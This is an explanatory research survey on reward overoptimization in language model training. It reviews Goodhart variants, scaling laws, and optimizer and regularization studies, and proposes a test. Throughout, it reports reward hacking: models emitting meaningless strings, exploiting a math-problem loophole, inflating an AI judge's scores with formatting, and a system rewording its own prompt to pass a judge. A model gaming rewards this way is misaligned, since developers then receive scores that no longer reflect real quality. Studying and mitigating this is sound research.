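These results illustrate Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided such failures into four kinds, and Gao and colleagues use two of them to interpret their curves.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the proxy is the gold reward plus independent random error, both following bell curves. Choosing answers with a high proxy score partly selects for quality and partly for lucky errors. The average gold reward of an answer with proxy score $\hat x$ is then

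$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + (\hat x - \mathbb{E}[\hat X])\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

where $X$ is the gold reward, $Z$ the error and $\hat X = X + Z$. If the two vary equally, an answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is on average 1 point better. The developer gets half of what the proxy promised, but the gold reward never falls, however long optimization continues. So regressional Goodhart can't explain the decline.

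Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization produces answers unlike those on which the proxy was accurate. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn to reward length, and optimization then makes answers so long that they get worse. The edge instantiation argument is about this kind of failure. Gao and colleagues think that extremal Goodhart causes most of the decline, which the constant $b$ captures, and that regressional Goodhart makes $a$ smaller than the proxy's own slope.

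Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a causal form of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy rewards something that merely accompanies quality, and an adversarial form, in which the system manipulates the proxy on purpose. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate the proxy this way and warned that their laws might break down for models that could. Today's models are far more capable than those they tested.

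An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a proxy that looks good can go wrong. A model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The proxy ranks the two common answers correctly and errs only on the rare one. Best-of-$n$ gives these averages:

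| Samples $n$ | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

With a few samples, the model mostly avoids B and quality improves. As the number of samples grows, C is nearly always among them and is selected. Going from 4 samples to 100 raises the proxy score by only 0.02 and almost halves the quality.

Optimizing a flawed proxy does not always produce this rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the proxy still ranks all answers correctly, so optimizing it does no harm. Whether a proxy causes harm depends on whether its errors favour the behaviours that optimization moves toward.

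*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-$n$ to an auction in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. With more optimization, the paper says, the true reward may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. It also states a theorem that for best-of-$n$ and similar methods the true reward changes direction at most once, whatever that reward is. This seems too strong. If the example also included an excellent answer D, with a quality of 1, the highest proxy score and a probability of 0.01% taken from C, quality would peak at about 0.84 with 4 samples, fall to 0.42 with 300, and approach 1 beyond 100,000, changing direction twice. The theorem needs the assumption that the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. The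 gold scores for the riddle about holes also changed direction more than once.

### Rare answers with enormous errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. They find that a KL penalty's protection against this error depends on whether the error has heavy tails, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

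Suppose the starting model gives answers with a reward error above $t$ with a heavy-tailed probability of $1/t^3$. Errors above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a billion. If training raises that to 1%, the average proxy reward rises by at least 10. Raising the probability of a set of answers from $p$ to a much larger but still small $\alpha$ adds a KL divergence of about $\alpha\ln(\alpha/p)$, here $0.01 \times \ln 10^7 \approx 0.16$. Training could instead raise the probability of errors above a million to 0.001%. The average proxy reward would again rise by at least 10, but the KL divergence would be only about 0.0003. The same gain in proxy reward therefore takes less KL divergence when the answers are more extreme. The probabilities of the other answers barely change, so the true utility doesn't improve.

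If the errors follow a bell curve instead, those above 1,000 have a probability of about $e^{-500{,}000}$, and the same trick costs around 5,000.

Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed errors, some models have an arbitrarily high proxy reward, almost no KL divergence from the starting model, and no more utility than it. With light-tailed errors that are independent of utility, weakening the KL penalty raises utility without limit. They then used two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion weights, to score tens of thousands of random or model-written texts. The scores roughly followed bell curves, although one set was ambiguous. They also searched for texts that the larger model scored too highly. Producing the best one they found 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, but would add about 13 to the KL divergence because the text was so improbable.

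The theorem implies that such reward models should be safe to optimize if their errors are independent of utility, but Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors were not independent, so that the answers a reward model overrates tend to be bad. Even a proxy that is right on average at every level of quality can fail if its errors are large for mediocre answers and zero for very good and very bad ones, because the highest scores then go mostly to mediocre answers.

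The theorem shows that catastrophic solutions exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues note that the outcome depends on training dynamics, and think it more likely that both reward and KL would grow. They add that a bounded or light-tailed reward removes this particular danger.

### How much a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how overoptimization depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one, in which the achievable gain grows as

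$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget.

Their model treats the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve. The best of $n$ draws lies about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations above the average, and picking it requires a KL divergence $K$ of about $\ln n$, so the gain grows as $\sqrt K$. This matches the early part of Gao and colleagues' best-of-$n$ curve. But $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and give no information about the others. However large a KL divergence is allowed, the developer can't do better than pick the best of those $2M$.

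The exact bound on the gain is $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \ln(1+2pM)\}}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gold reward and $p$ is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. With $p = 0.01$ and $M = 100{,}000$ comparisons, the gain is at most 3.9 standard deviations, and increasing the KL budget $K$ beyond about 7.6 doesn't raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons raise it by 14%. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a KL budget that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A better optimizer can reach the KL budget sooner, but it adds no information about which answers are good.

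They tested the law with a gold reward model of 70 billion weights and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$ with an $R^2$ of 0.97 to 0.99 (1 would be a perfect fit). When they added noise to the labels, $R^2$ fell to about 0.95 or 0.96, and for the smallest proxy $\ln M$ fitted about as well as its square root. They used best-of-$n$ and a mathematical reweighting of sampled answers, so the law still needs to be tested with reinforcement learning. The formula also describes the best possible use of the comparisons, so its curve levels off where the measured curves fall.

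Developers can push the peak back by collecting new comparisons during training. Gao and colleagues work out the effect by splitting a distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the total gold reward is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\ln\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\ln d) + b\,d\ln k$$

In the earlier example, four stages raise the gold reward at $d = 7.39$ from 0 to about 5.1. That figure is probably too optimistic, because the law fails at very short distances and the assumptions are untested. Each doubling of $k$ adds the same amount, so each extra round of comparisons adds less than the one before. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that retraining reward models slows overoptimization, but with diminishing gains.

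### Beyond the original setup

Some methods train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, using summaries of Reddit posts and models of 1 to 6.9 billion weights. Their gold reward was the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to a human-written one. It rose and then fell as they allowed more KL, and with wide KL budgets the models were often at their best after training on a quarter of the data. The reinforcement learning law from Gao and colleagues fitted well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so these data don't establish the logarithm.

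Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline partly to the many solutions that fit the comparisons equally well. Suppose there are three possible answers, one person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and the starting model gives A and B the same probability. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the trained model also gives A and B equal probabilities. It could give them 50% each, or 5% each with the other 90% on answer C, which nobody has judged. The comparisons don't determine the probability of C, just as a single training example didn't determine which weights with $a + b = 2$ to choose, so that probability depends on how training proceeds.

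In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall with a newer kind of reward. A rubric lists criteria for each prompt, such as "uses clear language", and an AI judge checks which ones an answer meets. Yang and colleagues trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights this way on medical and scientific questions. Every 20 steps, they graded answers to a separate set of questions with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another company.

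On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-weight model peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72% at step 600. On the scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. A judge that is always too strict or too lenient by the same amount would shift one curve up or down, but it couldn't make one fall while the other rises. But the stronger judge is still an AI model, and its errors could change as the answers do. The reward here can't exceed 100%, which rules out the heavy tails that Kwa and colleagues warn about, but not ordinary overoptimization.

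Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by changing the reward while keeping the same optimizer. At every step they ignored a random part of each rubric, so that no single criterion was reliably rewarded. With about half the criteria dropped, the 8-billion-weight model scored 57% on the scientific questions late in training, instead of 50%.

Sometimes the gold reward doesn't rise at all. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while its gold reward stayed around zero. The proxy rewarded surface features of the answers, and the model learned to produce them without getting more answers right. Stopping early wouldn't have helped, because the gold reward didn't improve early in training either.

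### Whether more capable models exploit a reward more

Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion weights, and the larger one did not appear to exploit the proxy's flaws sooner. It started out better and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. They tested only these two sizes.

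Rafailov and colleagues found that the 1-billion-weight model overoptimized almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-weight model was less prone to it. Smaller models also relied more on answer length, a simple feature that people's choices happened to favour. In Yang and colleagues' runs, size made no consistent difference. On the scientific questions, the average score late in training was 16 points below the peak for the smallest model, 22 for the middle one and 17 for the largest.

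Other evidence points the opposite way. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) compares these language model results with a 2022 study by Alexander Pan and colleagues, who trained agents in various simulated environments with flawed rewards. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than less capable ones. Gao and colleagues note that some of those environments showed sudden shifts in behaviour, which a smooth law fitted to weaker models would not predict.

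## Changing the training method while the reward stays the same

Experiments on overoptimization mostly vary the reward model or the length of training. Researchers can instead keep the reward fixed and change either the reinforcement learning algorithm, which turns the rewards of sampled answers into a gradient, or the optimizer.

### Muon and AdamW on household tasks

A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each prompt several times and compares each answer with the average of its group:

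$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(R_i-\bar R)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i)$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of answer $y_i$, $\bar R$ is the average reward of the $N$ answers, and $\pi(y_i)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y_i$. Suppose two of eight answers succeed and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of 0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25. A step along $g$ makes the successful answers more likely and the failed ones less likely.

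Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?*, kept the algorithm and the reward the same and replaced AdamW with Muon for the large weight matrices. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights on ALFWorld, a simulation in which an agent does household tasks by writing commands. Apart from a small penalty for invalid commands, the agent earns a reward only if it completes the task. They used GRPO and two extensions of it. GiGPO also compares actions the agent took in the same situation in different attempts, and GraphGPO scores an action by how much closer it brought the agent to the goal.

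Each run lasted 200 updates, and the main score was the average success rate over the evaluations from update 175 onwards. With GiGPO and the smallest model, Muon at the higher of two learning rates raised this score from 0.290 to 0.546. Across paired runs with five random seeds each, its average gain at that model size was 0.24 with GiGPO and 0.11 with each of the other algorithms.

Muon's advantage shrank where AdamW already did well. With GiGPO, the two larger models came close to the maximum under either optimizer, and Muon only got them there sooner. With GraphGPO and the largest model, AdamW at three times its usual learning rate almost matched Muon, averaging 0.853 over the whole run compared with 0.856.

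### Larger steps or better directions

Ruan and colleagues found that the root-mean-square change in the weights per update was 3.53 times as large under Muon as under AdamW. The ratio of the learning rates was much larger, about thirty ($3\times10^{-5}$ for Muon and $10^{-6}$ for AdamW), but Muon's update is a matrix with equal singular values, so its entries are small. For a matrix with 896 columns, they are typically about $1/\sqrt{896} \approx 0.033$, so a learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$ moves each weight by about $10^{-6}$.

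They then repeated the comparison with a version of Muon scaled down so that its updates were 0.80 times the size of AdamW's. In these runs, the success rate was 0.384 with AdamW, 0.656 with ordinary Muon and 0.255 with the scaled-down version. Muon's update directions therefore did not help when its updates were close to AdamW's in size.

Larger steps alone did not help either. Raising AdamW's learning rate to $3\times10^{-6}$ makes its updates about three times as large, and in the GiGPO runs the average success rate fell from 0.345 to 0.282. Success rates at this learning rate ranged from 0.026 to 0.628, and at $10^{-5}$ the agents stopped succeeding. So the gain needed both Muon's directions and the larger steps. The most likely explanation, which Ruan and colleagues give, is that Muon can take larger steps before training breaks down. They caution that their scaled version also changed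 how the update is divided among the layers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of direction.

Ruan and colleagues cite reports that Muon fails on some single-answer tasks, apparently because it strengthens weak gradient directions that are mostly noise.

In the GRPO runs, Muon moved the model further from its starting point than AdamW did in the same number of updates, although with the other algorithms this depended on the learning rate. If the reward had been flawed, the model could have passed the peak of the gold reward sooner with Muon. But the reward in ALFWorld was success at the task itself, which left almost nothing to exploit, so the study gives no evidence on whether Muon exploits a flawed reward more than AdamW does.

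### Searching over weights

A more radical change replaces the gradient altogether. Evolution strategies make many slightly different copies of a model, test them all, and move the weights towards the copies that did well. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied the method to all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion weights. Each iteration adds random noise to the weights to produce 30 copies. The update is

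$$\theta_{t} = \theta_{t-1} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $N$ is the number of copies and $\varepsilon_n$ is the noise in copy $n$ before scaling. $Z_n$ is that copy's reward, rescaled so that the average over the copies is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Copies that score above average pull the weights towards them, and the others push the weights away.

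GRPO and evolution strategies differ in how they explore as well as in how they update the model. GRPO samples different words from one model, while evolution strategies try changed copies of the model, each of which always gives its most probable answer.

Qiu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give short answers. The reward was minus the difference in length between the model's answer and the shortest correct one. For the prompt "Name one primary color", the shortest correct answer was "Red", so any three-character answer earned the highest reward, whether or not it was correct. The experiment used only two training prompts and eight test prompts.

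With no KL penalty or a very small one, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Larger penalties prevented this. Evolution strategies, which used no penalty, never did it. These are the averages over four runs, on a scale where the best rewards are around 1:

| Method | Reward | KL divergence from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no KL penalty (some runs gave nonsense) | 0.867 | 0.861 |
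| GRPO, penalty 0.01 (some runs gave nonsense) | 0.871 | 1.354 |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 |
| Evolution strategies, smaller noise | 0.889 | 0.274 |
| Evolution strategies, larger noise | 0.919 | 0.813 |

At about the same reward, models trained with evolution strategies stayed closer to the starting model, and their results were more consistent. The averages leave out the models that hacked the reward, which may be why the KL divergence doesn't fall as the penalty grows. A lower KL divergence doesn't prove that a model exploits its reward less. Apart from reporting the nonsense, Qiu and colleagues give no separate score for the quality of these answers.

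They found that evolution strategies were also more efficient on a different task, Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. Evolution strategies usually needed less than a fifth as many test answers as reinforcement learning to reach the same accuracy. The model with 7 billion weights reached a final accuracy of 66.8% with evolution strategies, compared with 52.8 to 55.1% with the reinforcement learning methods GRPO and PPO. Evolution strategies therefore learned faster on one task and exploited the reward less on another, which counts against the simple rule that more efficient training means more exploitation.

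Qiu and colleagues suggest a possible reason. Evolution strategies in effect maximize the average reward of models near the current weights, so a solution that works only at one exact setting of the weights scores badly. Suppose a model has one weight, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.001, as in most of their runs. If the reward has a narrow spike 1 unit high and 0.0002 wide, only about 8% of the noisy copies land on it, so the average reward is about 0.08. If it instead has a plateau half as high but 0.01 wide, nearly all the copies land on it and the average is 0.5. A method that scores only the current weights would rate the spike higher. The argument works only if reward hacks resemble spikes, and Qiu and colleagues say that direct evidence for their explanation is still missing.

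Sun, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *ESSAM*, criticise the Countdown experiments for training on only 200 examples. They also argue that plain evolution strategies tend to end at sharp solutions, nearly the opposite of what Qiu and colleagues suggest. In the *ESSAM* tests on GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, evolution strategies averaged 75.97%, PPO 77.72% and GRPO 78.34%, so the advantage of evolution strategies on Countdown did not carry over.

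Sun and colleagues' own version combines evolution strategies with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) and tests a second set of copies at slightly shifted weights. This raised the average to 78.27% and gave the best average score on five of six other tests. They measured accuracy but not reward hacking.

### Penalising steep slopes

The idea that reward hacks are sharp also underlies a remedy for ordinary reinforcement learning. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, subtract a penalty from the average reward $J$ and maximize

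$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\lVert\nabla J(\phi)\rVert^2$$

where $\phi$ stands for the weights and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the exact top of a peak, the slope is zero however sharp the peak is. But the noise in training keeps the weights moving around the top, and at a small distance from it the slope is proportional to the curvature, so the penalty is larger on sharper peaks. In practice, the method computes a second gradient at slightly shifted weights, as SAM does. This lengthened the weight update from 60 to 150 milliseconds in one experiment, where generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

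Ackermann and colleagues connect sharpness to the accuracy of the proxy reward through pairs of similar answers. They assume that similar answers have similar true quality. If the proxy gives two such answers very different scores, it must be wrong about at least one of them. The proxy's loss on pairwise comparisons, above the loss that the true reward would have, is then at least

$$2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P$$

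where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that turns a difference in score into a probability of winning, $L\delta$ is the most that the true quality of two similar answers can differ, $K$ is a larger gap in the proxy, and $P$ is the share of answer pairs that are similar but exceed that gap. Take $L\delta = 0.1$ and $K = 2$. The better answer should win at most 52.5% of the time, but the proxy predicts at least 88%. If a tenth of all pairs are like this, the extra loss is at least 0.025.

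The full argument also requires showing that a flat region in the weights contains few such pairs. Ackermann and colleagues assume for this step that answers vary continuously, like positions in space, but text doesn't. They also say the method could favour a flat region where the proxy is wrong.

Their experiments support part of the argument. In one run on summarising Reddit posts, the size of the gradient, the sharpness and the reward model's errors fell together late in each stage of training. The largest effects came from models that learned GSM8K problems from a flawed judge. The judge was a language model with 1.5 billion weights that saw the correct answer and gave each response a score from 1 to 5. Ackermann and colleagues also trained with a rule that checks the final answer and its format. The table gives true accuracy after training:

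| Training reward and model | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge, 0.5 billion weights | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| AI judge, 1.5 billion weights | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Rule, 0.5 billion weights | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule, 1.5 billion weights | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

When trained with the AI judge and no penalty, the larger model ended far worse than it began. With the smaller model, the judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy fell, and the answers filled with extra brackets and invented formatting tags as the gradient grew. Both penalties prevented the worst of this, and the gradient penalty left the models most accurate in all four comparisons.

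The judge's scores also rose less under the penalties, so these runs don't compare models at equal proxy reward. A more accurate model may have learned a better way to earn the reward, or the penalties may have limited how far training optimized the reward.

### Keeping to trusted directions

Another remedy restricts the direction of the update. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained a model with 3 billion weights on math problems containing a loophole that let it earn the reward without solving them. They measured the true reward on problems without the loophole.

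They first used singular value decomposition to find the strongest direction of the total change in each weight matrix since the start of training. In a run without hacking, this direction stayed fairly constant, with a similarity of about 0.8 between steps 20 and 80. In a run with hacking, the similarity was roughly 0.2 lower, and in some layers it fell below 0.1.

Their method therefore begins with a few steps of ordinary supervised training on clean data. It records the strongest output directions of the resulting change in each weight matrix and then, during reinforcement learning, discards the part of the gradient outside them:

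$$G_{\parallel} = U \Lambda U^\top G$$

Here $G$ is the gradient for one weight matrix, the columns of $U$ are the trusted directions, and $\Lambda$ weights each direction by its strength in the clean training. If a layer has two outputs and the only trusted direction changes the first, the projection keeps the first row of the gradient and sets the second to zero.

Deng and colleagues compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning, the gradient penalty and SAM, and report these true rewards:

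| Method | Highest | After one pass over the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |

Ordinary training was the most efficient of these methods when judged only by proxy reward. Its proxy reward reached about 0.9 within 50 steps because the model learned the loophole.

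The two methods that favour flat regions delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, which seems to conflict with the results under the AI judge. One possible explanation is that, as Ackermann and colleagues warned, a loophole that works on every problem could be a flat optimum, because small changes to the weights don't stop the model from using it. Tuning could also explain the difference in results. Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best strength of each penalty in some of their experiments, while Deng and colleagues describe one configuration shared by all the methods.

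The result for trusted directions is also preliminary. The method used clean training data that the other methods did not get, so part of its advantage may come from the extra information. With five or ten trusted directions, the model began to exploit the loophole after about 200 steps. Judging by the reported batch sizes, two passes over the data probably take about 190 steps, so the last column of the table seems to show results from just before the exploitation began. With one trusted direction, the model had not reached the same level of exploitation after 400 steps.

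### Weights, selection and prompts

A developer can also raise a score without changing the weights, by choosing among the model's answers, as in best-of-$n$, or by rewriting the instructions in its prompt. Rewriting the prompt can exploit a flawed score too. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a production system that revised its own prompt and raised the share of its explanations that passed an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary that the judge favoured, but the system's precision at finding defects did not improve.

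The paper compares the three routes on an invented example with five possible answers, the best of which has a true quality of 0.9. The model's average quality before optimization is 0.31. The paper represents training the weights with a formula that can shift probability freely among the answers, and changing the prompt with a more limited formula.

| Flaw in the score | Free change (weights) | Best-of-$n$ (selection) | Limited change (prompt) |
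|---|---|---|---|
| Overrates two rare answers | Peaks at 0.67, ends at 0.40 | Peaks at 0.68, falls towards 0.10 | Ends at 0.60 |
| Overrates one common bad answer | Falls from the start | Falls from the start | Ends at 0.04 |

The limited method is safest when the flaw concerns rare answers, because it can't concentrate on them, but it offers no protection when the flaw concerns an answer the model already gives half the time. These results depend on the invented numbers and on how far the paper pushes each method, so they can't be used to rank the three methods. But they undermine the idea that a less powerful method is always safer.

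### When a reward leaves the choice open

Suppose a program that checks answers gives a reward of 1 to the right answer and mistakenly gives the same reward to one wrong answer. Before training, the model gives the right answer 30% of the time, the accepted wrong answer 10% of the time, and rejected answers otherwise. It can earn the full reward by always giving the right answer, always giving the accepted wrong one, or giving any mixture of the two. As in the model whose only training example required $a + b = 2$, many solutions score equally well, and the training method can determine which one the model reaches.

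A KL penalty removes this freedom, at least in theory. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $r$ is the reward. Both accepted answers earn the same reward, so their probabilities grow by the same factor and stay in the ratio of three to one. As the penalty weakens, the model approaches 75% right and 25% wrong, and any optimizer that reaches this optimum ends at the same place.

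In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested how far real training departs from this prediction. They trained a tiny transformer, with about 100,000 weights, on 64 multiplication problems. The model could give only 100 answers, so they could calculate the probability of each one exactly. The checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer for each problem. Before training, about 13% of the rewarded answers were wrong, on average over the problems.

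They then varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, while keeping the checker's overall error rate the same. With Adam, training reduced the wrong share to 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem. When all 64 problems accepted the same one, the wrong share averaged 16%, with large differences between runs. The gap was larger with plain SGD, where the shares were 5% and 100%, respectively.

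The effect arises because the problems share weights. Training on problems that accept a wrong answer raises that answer's probability, and training on problems that reject it lowers it. In a simplified model, the net push has the sign of $u - V$, where $u$ is the share of problems that accept the answer and $V$ is the share of the model's answers that currently earn a reward. With $u = 0.5$, training favours the wrong answer when $V$ is 0.3 and suppresses it when $V$ is 0.6. The pattern disappeared when Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network.

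The learning rate mattered as much as the number of problems that shared the error. When every problem accepted the same wrong answer, Adam runs at three of the five learning rates earned almost the same reward from the checker. The smallest of those three rates raised the share of wrong answers by about 3 percentage points, and the next one up raised it by 60. So changing only the step size can determine whether a model learns the task or the flaw, even when the proxy reward is nearly equal. The network was very small, and Li and colleagues deliberately put the wrong answers into its earlier training, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about large models.

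### A direct test of two optimizers

Li and colleagues included Adam and SGD to check that their pattern was general, and they don't rank the two by how much models trained with each exploit the checker. Ruan and colleagues compared Muon with AdamW, but they used a reward with almost nothing to exploit. Neither study tests whether AdamW and Muon produce equally good models when they earn the same score from the same flawed reward, which is the question that matters most to a developer switching optimizers.

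A direct test would start both optimizers from the same model and use the same prompts, algorithm and proxy reward. The gold reward could come from a larger reward model, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, or from a set of problems with the loophole removed, as in Deng and colleagues' experiments. The researchers would save each model often during training and plot the gold reward against the proxy reward.

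If the optimizers differ only in speed, the two curves should coincide, and the only added risk is passing the peak sooner. If the curves separate, the optimizers exploit the reward to different degrees even at equal scores. Plotting the gold reward against training steps would not distinguish these cases.

The experiment should test each optimizer at several learning rates, because Li and colleagues found large differences between learning rates at equal reward. To separate the effect of update size from that of update direction, one set of AdamW runs should have updates as large as Muon's, and one set of Muon runs should have updates as small as AdamW's. Some runs should have no KL penalty, because the theory predicts that a penalty hides differences between optimizers if training runs to the end.

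The starting model could also bias the result. In the fine-tuning experiments with GPT-2, a model forgot least when the second stage of training used the same optimizer as the first. If the same holds in reinforcement learning, Muon might look worse only because AdamW had trained the starting model. A fair test would use two starting models, one trained with each optimizer.

A small version of the test would not take much compute. The 200-update runs that Ruan and colleagues timed took about 10.6 hours each on a machine with eight GPUs. Testing two optimizers at four learning rates with five random seeds would require 40 runs, or about 18 days on one such machine. Adding a second starting model would double that.
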